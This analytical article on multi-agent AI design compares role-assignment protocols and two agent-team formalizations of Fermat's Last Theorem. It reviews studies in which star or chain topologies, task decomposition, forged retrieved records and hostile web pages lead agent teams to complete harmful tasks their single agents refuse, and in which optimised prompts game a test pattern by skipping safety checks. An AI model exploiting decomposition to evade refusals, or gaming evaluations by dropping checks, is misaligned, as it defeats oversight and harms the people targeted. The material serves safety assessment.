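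The four main protocols differ in which agents choose the roles and in what information an agent has when it acts. The scores in the last column come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent has to go on | Model calls for N agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The role and phase it received | N + 1 | 0.640 |
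| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of every agent before it | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | The roles the others intend to take | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | A record of roles from earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

An agent in the Sequential protocol can also decline to take part, if it judges that it has nothing to add.

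The tasks were synthetic and came in four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks, such as a security review of an API, involved only one field. Third-level tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security model, had several dependent phases across three or more fields. The hardest tasks involved conflicts between stakeholders, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief.

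A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum divided by the maximum:

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

The lowest possible score is therefore 0.25. The judge also graded relevance to the organisation's mission, which Dochkina reports separately.

In the main comparison, 16 agents worked on third-level tasks, with 120 tasks per model. Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 and 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 and 0.713 with GLM-5. Sequential scored 12 to 14% higher with each model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). For Claude, the gap is a little under two points on the 16-point scale.

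Dochkina concludes that the best arrangement combines a little fixed structure with a lot of freedom. The pilot supports the structure as much as the freedom. In the pilot, the Coordinator protocol beat both of the more autonomous protocols by about a quarter, so the experiment does not support removing structure in general. The agents that chose roles simultaneously could not see one another's choices and duplicated work.

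### How far the result carries

The paper's subtitle contrasts self-organising agents with "designed structures", but in all four protocols, agents choose the roles at runtime. Even the coordinator is a language model that assigns roles during the run. The designers fixed the procedure for choosing roles, so the main result provides little evidence about whether people should write the roles in advance.

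The protocols also differ in the information agents have, not only in autonomy. A Sequential agent reads its predecessors' finished work, while agents under a coordinator work in parallel and have no such work to read. Dochkina attributes Sequential's success to this information. The comparison doesn't include agents that work in the same order with assigned roles, so it can't separate the value of choosing a role from the value of reading earlier work.

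A smaller test with eight agents addresses the question more directly by comparing freely chosen roles with fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher when agents chose their roles (0.594, against 0.574 with fixed roles), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519, against 0.574). Dochkina interprets this as a capability threshold above which models gain from freedom and below which they need structure.

That idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The evidence comes from two models, the differences are about 0.3 and 0.9 points out of 16, and the paper gives no significance test for either. GLM-5 also appears among the strong models in the comparison of Sequential with Coordinator, so it's unclear where the threshold lies. Stronger models have appeared since these runs in February and March 2026, so if the threshold is real, it now matters mostly to people who build with small or cheap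 models.

The grading is also open to doubt because no human checked a sample of the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that a language model may prefer long answers, and a line of agents that each add to the previous one's work seems likely to produce them. The judge was GPT-4o in the earlier series and GPT-5.4 in the last, so it is fair to compare scores within a series, such as 0.875 and 0.767, but not across series.

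Another result in the paper is a reason to be wary of the scale as a whole. In fixed topologies with 32 agents, the small GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that strong models do badly under imposed structure. The setup could equally be the cause, and Dochkina reports that rate limits stopped some models from completing all their tasks.

For safety, the largest gap in Dochkina's results is that they include no separate risk score for any protocol. She defines a risk score for errors and compliance failures and gives it 15% of the weight in a combined index, on which Sequential scores 0.510 and Coordinator 0.478. A team could produce better plans and break more rules without the tables showing it.

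Freely chosen roles also make a reviewer's work harder. Eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names during the experiment, and 54% of all role names appeared only once. A reviewer can't approve such roles one by one, but can approve the set of tools each agent holds, provided a new role never gives an agent a new tool.

Dochkina also proposes dividing control so that people set the mission and values, the system may propose changes to standards and auditing for people to approve, and the system handles coordination alone. The nearer a decision is to "why", the more human control it gets. Nobody has tested this scheme, and the rule would sort some decisions badly. In the reporting system, for example, the choice of an email address is far from "why" and would get little human control, but it is the decision that allows the sales table to leak.

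### Which structure suits which task

Dochkina's smallest team had four agents, so her results can't show whether a team was needed at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, included that comparison. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose separate outputs the system combines
- a centralised team under an orchestrator
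- a decentralised team of peers
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and links between peers

The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from three companies and six benchmarks on web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and terminal use. It kept the task prompts, tools and computing budget the same for every architecture, which earlier comparisons often did not do.

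No team structure did best on every task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the centralised team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, in relative terms. On game planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent, and independent agents did worst. On web browsing, decentralised teams gained 9.2%. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

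The shared budget explains part of the losses. Four agents that split one agent's token allowance each have fewer tokens to think with, and they spend some of those on messages. Sharing the budget makes the comparison fair, but a company willing to pay for a larger team might see smaller losses.

By Kim and colleagues' measure of error amplification, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They credit the orchestrator, which checks the results before combining them. Dochkina's coordinator didn't check results. Her count of calls includes one for the coordinator at the start, to assign the roles, and none at the end. "Centralised" therefore means different things in the two papers, and a designer who wants the benefit that Kim and colleagues measured has to fix both the checking step and the team's structure in advance. The errors they measured were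 unintentional, so the results are not direct evidence of how the same teams would handle a harmful request.

The researchers used these runs to build a statistical model to predict performance. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, meaning that it accounted for about 37% of the variation in scores it had not been fitted to. It was much better at picking the best architecture, which it identified correctly for 87% of held-out configurations. Both results can hold because it is often possible to tell which of two designs will do better without knowing how well either will do.

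The model's 87% accuracy should be discounted somewhat. Random guessing among five architectures would be right 20% of the time, and always naming the most frequent winner would be right at least that often, probably more. Some of the model's inputs also measure how a team behaved, such as its overhead and message traffic, so a designer needs trial runs before using the model.

The study fixed every architecture before its run, so its results bear on which structure to fix and are some of the better evidence for selection. If one company's requests include both financial analysis and step-by-step planning, any single template will suit some of them badly, and choosing between a centralised team and a lone agent for each request may capture much of the benefit. The study gives no evidence that agents have to invent the structure themselves.

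### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Benchmark tasks are short. The best public example of a long job done under two different divisions of control is a pair of mathematical projects at Anthropic. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a mathematician would skip.

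In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalization, which dozens of its Claude agents had written over 11 days in August. In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform that Anthropic then adopted.

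*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents post statements to be proved. Nobody can change a statement after it is published. Another agent can prove it outright or reduce it to smaller statements, which then become open tasks for anyone. The platform accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the posted statement, with no gaps and no new assumptions. Each statement has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work, and a shared graph records which statements depend on which. The agents used the graph to decide what to attempt next.

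This design fixes the format of the work and the test for accepting it, and lets the agents decide how to reach the proof. An unhelpful intermediate statement wastes effort, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean still has to accept the proof of the final statement. The weak point is that Lean checks whether a proof fits its statement, not whether the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. Their remedy is to have people review a small core (the goal, the definitions and the main milestones) and let agents add everything else without review.

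In the Fermat project, people supplied even less. According to Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line goal, though a researcher occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise. The agents wrote all the other statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them. This checking was useful but imperfect. On the last day, an agent reviewing a false lemma approved it, and another agent found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove it.

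The team didn't rely on the platform's "proved" label either. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as one project, and ran two independent checking tools on the result. These checks didn't depend on how the agents had organised themselves, so they would have been equally good evidence for a proof from any other team.

The platform's format had agents work on each statement in isolation, which kept them from interfering with each other but also led them to prove the same things repeatedly. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines are copies.

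In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second formalization, done without the platform or a researcher's direction. A thousand agents finished it in 28.7 hours. They used roughly two billion output tokens, a third as many as the September team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The harness gave each agent a shell, a file editor, Lean and its own branch of a shared code repository. The agents also shared one database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead. Keeping a hierarchy was perhaps wise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had reported that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each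 other as tools, but struggle as peers with no clear hierarchy.

| Decision | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Final theorem | Fixed | Fixed |
| Milestones and definitions | Open: the agents wrote them | Fixed: the prompt listed 59 milestones, and the team supplied the definitions |
| Proved material at the start | Lean's main library, and 106 files adapted from two other projects | Lean's main library, and 47 lemmas from the September proof |
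| How to split the remaining work | Open, but in the platform's format | Open |
| Who does which part | Agents chose, with the graph as a guide | The lead assigned parts, and agents claimed tasks in the database |
| Where to keep plans and notes | The platform held the statements and their links | Open: the agents organised the database |
| Direction during the run | A researcher's occasional priorities | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
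| What counts as a proof | Fixed: Lean decides | Fixed: Lean decides, and a grader checks each submission |

The November team worked within firm limits. Each agent had its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine with no internet access. Every request to the model, the repository or the database went through one gateway. A classifier examined each shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards. Martin justifies the layers by arguing that no single defence is enough to contain a team of agents. The separate machines also solved the shortages of memory, disk or processing power that had forced more than half of the runs with 100 agents to stop or restart on one shared machine.

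Two features of this setup would deserve attention in an inventory. First, the lead and the helpers had the same tools, so only the prompt established the hierarchy, and the lead's authority depended on the helpers going along with it. Second, the sandboxes separated the machines, but the agents could still communicate because any of them could leave text in the database for others to read. The database served the same purpose as the shared folder in the reporting system, on a much larger scale. Such sharing was tolerable here because no agent could reach the internet and the database held nothing more sensitive than mathematics.

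The finished proof shows that agents can do a lot within such limits. It doesn't test the limits, because a team that never tries anything dangerous can finish its work as easily under weak controls as under strong ones. Anthropic's accounts of the September project don't describe comparable controls, so comparing the two projects can't show whether more freedom to organise made the agents less safe.

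### What the two proofs can show about structure

The November and September teams differed in more than size and tools. The November team ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the September model was roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The November team also started with definitions, milestones and 47 proved lemmas that the September team had to work out for itself or do without. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't establish that 1,000 agents with general tools beat a few dozen on a purpose-built platform, or that builders should stop designing coordination.

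The milestones and definitions supplied to the agents are a form of structure, and they are almost exactly the core that Chen and colleagues want people to settle in advance. The November experiment removed the fixed coordination tools but added fixed mathematics, so it would be wrong to call it the freer of the two.

The speed comparison also needs care, because the November run was faster at least partly because more agents worked at once, although it used fewer tokens. Its thousand agents worked for 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours in total. To match that in 11 days, the September team would have needed about 109 agents, which is more than "dozens" normally suggests. Each side also has only one finished proof, and chance can matter a lot in a run where one early plan shapes everything after it.

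A cleaner test would run the same model several times with Prove2Me and several times with the plain database, using the same milestones and lemmas each time. Until someone does that, the November result supports only the claim that a special coordination platform was not necessary for this task, with a strong model, a good set of milestones and an exact checker. Earlier teams had failed without one, which suggests that builders should try removing old scaffolding when they change models and see whether anything breaks.

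So much freedom was probably safe for the result mostly because the checker was exact. A helper could misunderstand its task, follow a hopeless plan or write nonsense in the database, and Lean would still reject a bad proof. Most systems have no equivalent. Where a checker does exist, it covers only the final product and misses some harms that happen while the agents are producing it. For example, checking a sales report for accuracy wouldn't undo an email that an agent sent to a stranger while preparing it.

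### A division for the reporting system

Dochkina's scores, the benchmark results and the two proofs are about getting work done, and none of them covers leaks or misuse. They can help a designer decide where flexibility is worth having, but safety decisions need a more direct argument. For each row of the inventory, the designer can ask what happens if an agent chooses badly and whether anything would catch the mistake before it does harm.

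The mailer's choice of address fails that test. Nothing catches a wrong address, nobody can recall the email, and the report goes to the same managers every week. The company loses almost nothing by fixing the recipients. The link between the web searcher and the database reader is nearly as easy to give up, because the planner can tell the web searcher which products to look for. Removing the link also leaves a hostile web page with one fewer route to the sales records.

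Other rows should stay open or bounded. Nobody can list in advance which web pages will be useful. The planner should keep its two optional fact-checkers, because figures could conflict and a checker that can only read web pages and answer the planner can do limited damage. The designers could also write a branch that calls a fact-checker whenever two sources differ by more than a set amount. That would catch conflicts that the planner might otherwise resolve without reporting them, but only if the harness receives the figures in a form it can compare.

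The shared folder is the hardest row to decide. It keeps long notes out of the agents' messages but reopens the path from the web searcher to the mailer. With only four agents and a short report, the planner can pass the notes along itself, so the folder is probably not worth keeping, though a team of a thousand agents could hardly work without something like it.

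## Testing how a fixed architecture affects safety

Suppose the reporting system's designers choose the star, give each agent its own tools and drop the shared folder. An assessor then has a full diagram of the fixed part, but the evidence so far suggests that nobody can reliably infer from it how the system will respond to a harmful request. In one experiment, replacing a star with a chain roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o agents completed harmful tasks in a web browser, but more than doubled it when the tasks involved writing code.

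That result comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. Hagag and colleagues ran three existing tests of whether a single agent will carry out harmful requests, both on single agents and on teams of agents. The attacker is a malicious user who can type any request but can't alter the models or the software. The study doesn't cover hidden instructions in web pages, which are the main threat to the sales table, or agents that an attacker already controls.

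### Three environments and 13 designs

| Environment | Harmful tasks | Categories include | Harmless tasks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | Phishing, fraud, defamation | 42 | 6 |
| Coding | 160 | Eight kinds of malware | 50 | 2 |
| Desktop | 44 | Disinformation, harassment, forgery | 50 | 3 |

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 went through all three environments.

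The first of the 13 designs is a single agent that holds every tool. Three designs pair an orchestrator with one executor and differ in how detailed the plan is and how often the executor reports back. Three more are stars with two, three or four specialists. Two designs change the topology, connecting four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four are versions of the four-specialist star and the mesh in which agents can reread their own reasoning or see everything the others have done. No prompt contained safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

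Each run ended in one of four ways:

- **Planning refusal:** the system declined before doing anything.
- **Execution refusal:** the work began, but an agent declined its part.
- **Harmful action:** the system took a harmful step without completing the task.
- **Harmful task:** the system completed what the user asked for.

Language models graded the runs, and the researchers reviewed the cases that looked wrong. They also spot-checked 10% of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of those grades. They corrected these errors, but the grades they didn't check probably contain similar ones, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

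### The ranking of topologies reverses

The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Design | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest design in the browser and the least risky team in the other two environments. The swap between star and chain is too large to be explained by which tasks were tested. The mesh's advantage over a single agent in the browser is much less certain, because the difference is only seven completed tasks against ten. The desktop column is even weaker evidence, with 2, 4, 7 and 6 completed tasks out of 44.

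The safety ranking of the architectures can also change with the model. In the browser, Qwen3-VL, like GPT-4o, completed the largest share of harmful tasks as a star, at 37%, compared with 21% as a chain and 20% as a mesh. Llama 70B completed 36% as a mesh, 35% as a star and 26% as a chain. An assessor who assumed from GPT-4o's results that a mesh is the safest design for browser work would have been wrong about Llama.

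The effect of topology also depends on the task when the threat is a corrupted communication channel. Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time and measured how often the attack succeeded. In customer service, it succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, while in a debate task the average was only 7%. They point out that the customer-service agents each held different facts, so one false message could mislead the supervisor, whereas the debaters had all received the question.

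### Splitting roles and sharing memory

As a single agent, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks. Adding a second agent did not by itself raise this rate, which was 3 to 5% with an orchestrator and one executor. The rate rose when specialists divided the browser's actions between them, to 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. Planning refusals fell from 75% to between 40 and 45%.

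In the coding tests, every team did worse than the single agent, including those with one executor. The rate fell from 25.6% with two specialists to 17.5% with four. Planning refusals dropped from 84% to as low as 14%, but executors then refused up to 39% of the tasks. An assessor who examined only the orchestrator would have missed most of the refusals in those teams. Neither the number of agents nor the degree of specialisation predicts the result across the two environments.

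Hagag and colleagues found no consistent benefit from shared memory. Of six combinations of topology and environment, they counted one that improved, two that got worse and three that showed no clear effect. The changes are small enough that even this tally is doubtful. In the desktop mesh, harm rose from 13.6% to 15.9% and then 18.2% as agents saw more, an increase of one harmful task at each step. The largest improvement was in the coding mesh, where harm fell from 20.6% to 15%, and chance could plausibly explain that too. These results give a designer no reason to expect agents to refuse more when they can see one another's work.

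### Good performance on harmless tasks

GPT-4o completed 39 of the 42 harmless browser tasks as a single agent and 40 or 41 as a specialist star, but the stars completed about three to four times as many harmful tasks. A company that tested these designs only on harmless tasks would have no reason to avoid the riskier ones.

Better performance doesn't consistently make a system less safe either, so both performance and safety have to be measured. The browser mesh completed only 34 of the harmless tasks with private memory and 41 with shared memory, while its rate of harmful completion barely changed, from 7% to 8%.

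A low harm rate can also come from a model's inability to do the tasks. GPT-4o completed at most one of the 50 harmless desktop tasks in any design, so its low completion rate on harmful desktop tasks may partly reflect trouble operating a desktop. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the harmless tasks as a single agent, and it also completed more of the harmful ones (11.4%, compared with GPT-4o's 4.5%).

### How far newer models resist

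Elsewhere the newer models did much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the harmful coding tasks in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the browser tasks. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the architecture.

Counting only completed tasks understates the harm, however. When GPT-5.4 worked in the browser as an orchestrator that handed a detailed plan to one executor, it completed 3% of the harmful tasks but took some harmful action in another 25%. As a single agent, it completed none and took some harmful action in 3%. Some partial actions, such as sending the first of several messages, do damage even if the system doesn't finish the task.

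*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up that used the same browser tests with newer models, supports the main pattern. Qwen3-235B completed 17% of the harmful tasks as a single agent, 36% in a star topology and 22% in a mesh. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the star and the single agent is 7 to 31 points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed between 0 and 5% in every topology. Adding a security instruction to the prompts cut the Qwen star's rate from 36% to 7%, so tests without such an instruction may overstate the risk of systems that have one. *ORBIT* is not an independent replication, because it shares its lead authors and test tasks with the first study.

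In the same month, a separate team (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reached a more mixed result in *Delegated Misalignment*. They tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks, first with each model working alone and then with two copies of it, one of which could delegate to the other. The table shows how often the models fully complied.

| Model | Alone (%) | Delegating to a copy of itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
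| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5 | 28.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 4.1 |

The direction of the effect again depends on the model, and with Claude the extra agent filtered out some harmful requests. The large increases need discounting because the second column counts a task whenever the receiving agent fully carried out its instruction, even if the delegating agent had tried to remove the harmful part. The graders judged that GPT-5 passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks. Ying and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's attempts to remove the harm were often incomplete, but some of the 36.7% may have been harmless work.

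The delegating agent's prompt also contained pressure to perform, such as a deadline, which could encourage compliance by itself. When the researchers removed this pressure for DeepSeek, full execution fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, and the share of tasks in which it passed on harmful intent fell from 65.3% to 28.6%, close to the 30.6% it complied with when working alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the effect of delegation varies between models than that delegation itself makes most models less safe.

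### What each agent sees

Hagag and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on how much of the whole request each agent sees. In their star, a specialist starts each job with an empty memory and receives only the orchestrator's instruction, so it doesn't see the user's request unless the orchestrator copies it in. In one of their transcripts, a single GPT-4o agent refuses a social-engineering task, but a star of GPT-4o agents completes it in four steps, each an ordinary form entry or click. In the mesh, the agents can see the overall goal, so any of them may recognise it as harmful.

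The study can't show that this is the cause, because changing the topology changes several things at once. The star has five agents and the mesh has four. The star's orchestrator is also prompted to split up the job, and no agent in the mesh has a prompt like that.

Two results don't fit this explanation well. The star's orchestrator sees the whole request, just as the single agent does, yet planning refusals in the browser fell from 75% to 45%. Letting every agent read the others' actions and reasoning should have revealed much of the request, but it left the star's rate almost unchanged. A cleaner experiment, which none of the 13 designs provides, would keep the star as it is and add the user's original request to each specialist's input.

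Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest direct test in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. In their tasks the user's instruction is harmless, and the danger lies in what the agent encounters or does along the way, such as entering a password on a phishing page. They picked 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but had never refused as the screen-operating member of a team. They then ran the model alone again, with either the original instruction or the list of subtasks that the team's orchestrator had written. The model caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks with the original instruction and in 79.1% with the list.

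Only the input changed, so breaking up a request can weaken refusal even when no other agent takes part. The gap is probably larger than on ordinary tasks, since the researchers chose tasks where the agent team had already failed.

The result also suggests that the explanation needs correcting, because the model had the complete list of subtasks. The list seems to have left out the user's purpose. When Ding and colleagues asked the model to reconstruct the original instruction from the list, the reconstructed version led to harm in 86.1% of the tasks. If purpose is what matters, showing each agent more of the work won't help unless the agent is also given the reason for it.

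The size of each delegated piece may also affect the orchestrator. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it had to hand over two steps at a time and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. Ding and colleagues think that writing out a full plan makes the danger easier to recognise. Not having to write one might explain why the orchestrators of specialist stars refused so little. But delegating in smaller pieces doesn't always make a system less safe. In the first study's browser tests, the design that delegated one action at a time to a single executor had the lowest harm rate, at 3%.

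### A test plan for the fixed part

The assessor can't tell from the diagram how safe a system is, so they have to test it. Fixing the architecture makes this practical, because the assessor can run the same design many times, and the results apply to the deployed system as long as nothing else changes. Individual runs will still differ, especially in a mesh, where the agents choose whom to delegate to.

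Testing each agent separately is not enough to certify a system as safe, even if every agent is safe on its own. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified (2026)* proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system, though the proof does not show how common such pairs are.

The test should use the exact model that will fill each role. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records among the files that an agent had to search. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted one type of forgery in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself. When it delegated the reading to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the system gave the false answer in 75 of 180 trials. When it delegated to a second Opus 5, the system never gave the false answer. Forged records are a different threat from a malicious user, and the gap appeared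 mainly with forgeries that the stronger model could detect. Even so, an assessor who tested the reporting system with one strong model in every role could miss a failure that appears when a cheaper model is used as the web searcher.

The tasks should come from the system's real work. For the reporting system, harmful requests might be to misuse confidential records or make a competitor's figures misleading. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart that needs the same agents and tools, so that a design can't pass by refusing everything.

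The assessor then changes one choice at a time and runs the same tasks on each version:

| Version | Difference from the planned star | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | The rate for the planned design |
| One agent | A single agent holds every tool | Whether dividing the work changes the rate |
| Full request | Every agent also receives the user's original request | Whether missing context weakens refusals |
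| Extra link | The web searcher and database reader can message each other | Whether a route around the planner adds risk |
| Cheaper model | A smaller model runs the web searcher | Whether the weakest model lets more through |

The third version is the experiment missing from the published work. It won't suit a system in which the user's request is itself confidential.

Changing one thing at a time keeps the work manageable. Five choices with two options each give 32 designs, but comparing a baseline with five single changes takes only six runs of the test. This method can miss changes that are dangerous only in combination, so if the designers adopt several changes, the assessor should test the combined design before it goes live.

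For each run, the assessor should record which of the four outcomes occurred, and count malfunctions separately. *From Monoliths to Swarms (2026)* compared single agents with teams on web tasks. In one of its tests, 26 attacks on a GPT-based team failed, 22 of them because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. This looks like safety in the results, but it could disappear once somebody fixes the bug. People should also check a sample of the grades, including runs that the grading model marked as safe.

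The number of tasks depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two designs at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of harm. Telling 10% from 31%, the single agent and the star in the browser, takes about 54 tasks per design. Telling 10% from 7%, the single agent and the mesh, takes about 1,350. Using the same tasks for both designs usually reduces these numbers, because the assessor can compare the designs task by task. A perfect score has limits too: if a system completes none of 100 harmful tasks, the 95% interval used in *ORBIT* still allows a true rate of up to 3.7%.

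Any change to a fixed row of the inventory calls for repeating the same tests, even if the change looks like routine engineering. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* replaced the text messages between agents with trained links that carry internal numerical values, and kept the models and roles the same. The training data for the links was harmless. In a two-agent system of small models, the score for complying with harmful requests rose from 4.4% to 31.1%. Performance on harmless tasks improved in five of the six comparisons across the systems tested, so the usual performance tests would have favoured the change.

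## Testing what agents do when they choose and interact

Repeated tests of a fixed design show how it behaves on average. But the planner still chooses which agents to ask, in what order and how often, so two runs of the same request can take different routes. An assessor can only sample these routes, and the sample may miss a dangerous one.

### Counting the routes

A fixed pipeline has one sequence of steps. If the planner in the reporting system can make between one and five delegations, each to any of the three specialists, the number of possible sequences is

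3 + 3² + 3³ + 3⁴ + 3⁵ = 363

Now suppose the designers let the specialists query one another. During each delegation, the specialist at work may query nobody or either of its two colleagues, so each delegation can go 3 × 3 = 9 ways:

9 + 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ + 9⁵ = 66,429

That extra freedom multiplies the count by 183, and the total still doesn't include the fact-checkers or the messages the agents send each other.

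If a route has probability p of occurring in a run, the probability that it occurs in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and 300 runs, this is about 74%, so the tester will probably not see the route. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. How much this matters depends on how often people use the system. A company that produces one report a week would encounter the route about once in 19 years, but a vendor that runs the system for a thousand such companies would encounter it about once a week.

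### Why the counts can mislead

Most of those sequences differ in ways that don't affect safety. If a tester only wants to know whether the web searcher ever queries the database reader, the 66,429 sequences fall into two groups: 28,981 with such a query and 37,448 without. The tester needs a reasonable number of runs from each group and can ignore most other differences. *GraphACM* (2026) describes a way to group recorded runs like this, by merging equivalent states into a single graph that shows where the runs diverge.

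Testers still have to decide which runs count as equivalent, and order can matter. If the mailer sends the report before the web searcher opens a hostile page, the page can't affect the email. The reverse order is dangerous because the page can affect the email, even though both runs use the same links between agents.

A count also doesn't show how likely each sequence is. In the reporting system, 44% of the possible sequences include a query from the web searcher to the database reader, but the agents might send that query in only one run in a thousand. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that repeated runs mostly used the same links between agents, though often in a different order. The amount of variation depended on the design. When different models ran the same system, the average similarity of their call graphs was 0.97 for one design and 0.47 for another,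 Plan-and-Execute.

A rare route can still be the harmful one. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Instead of waiting for a rare route to occur, a tester can use the harness to insert the query in 50 runs and count how often the database reader discloses something confidential. If that happens in 20 of the 50, and the query occurs naturally once in a thousand runs, the estimated leak rate is 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000 runs. The estimate is rough because the tester's query may differ from one the web searcher would write.

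All of these figures depend on the inputs used in the tests. A route that occurs once in a thousand runs with ordinary web pages may occur in most runs when a page contains an instruction to take it, and 3,000 tests on ordinary pages would not reveal this. Repeating one request 3,000 times has a similar weakness, because it samples the agents' choices thoroughly but covers only one request.

### When agents ask before they act

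Peer queries are an example of a choice that depends on circumstances. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested when agents will give up a small reward to find out something that mainly helps a colleague. In the basic game, each of two agents must pick from a list of options with published values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by giving up a small reward to make a query. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents pick the best safe option.

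GPT-5.6 Sol queried in 98.9% of cases when a query cost 0.15 points and in 4.4% when it cost 0.40. Much of that drop was reasonable, because above 0.30 the queries cost the team more than they gained. A second experiment separated the team's interest from the agent's. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied α, the agent's share of the credit for team success. Querying paid off for the agent itself only if

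α > 0.35 + k

where k is the cost of the query and 0.35 is the reward it gave up. The query helped the team on both sides of this line. Just below the line, Sol never queried, and just above it, Sol always did.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its payoff, but in the full game it queried only 55.6% of the time even when queries didn't reduce its points. A query rate from one setup is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. These games deducted points for queries, so the results don't show how agents respond to a step limit or a token budget. Still, a tester has good reason to examine whether a tighter budget makes agents skip their checks.

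Malenfant also had an automatic optimiser rewrite the agents' prompts to raise their scores. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a pattern in the test cases, in which the unsafe option always had the highest published value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original prompts, the same model succeeded in 89.1% of cases with the pattern removed and 100% of cases with it reversed.

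Three optimised prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 also each reached 100% on the original cases. One queried every time and kept its perfect score when the pattern changed. The other two almost never queried and failed in the same way as Muse. The success rates on the original cases did not show this difference, which is a strong argument for recording whether agents actually made the checks that a design relies on.

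### Similar agents making the same choice

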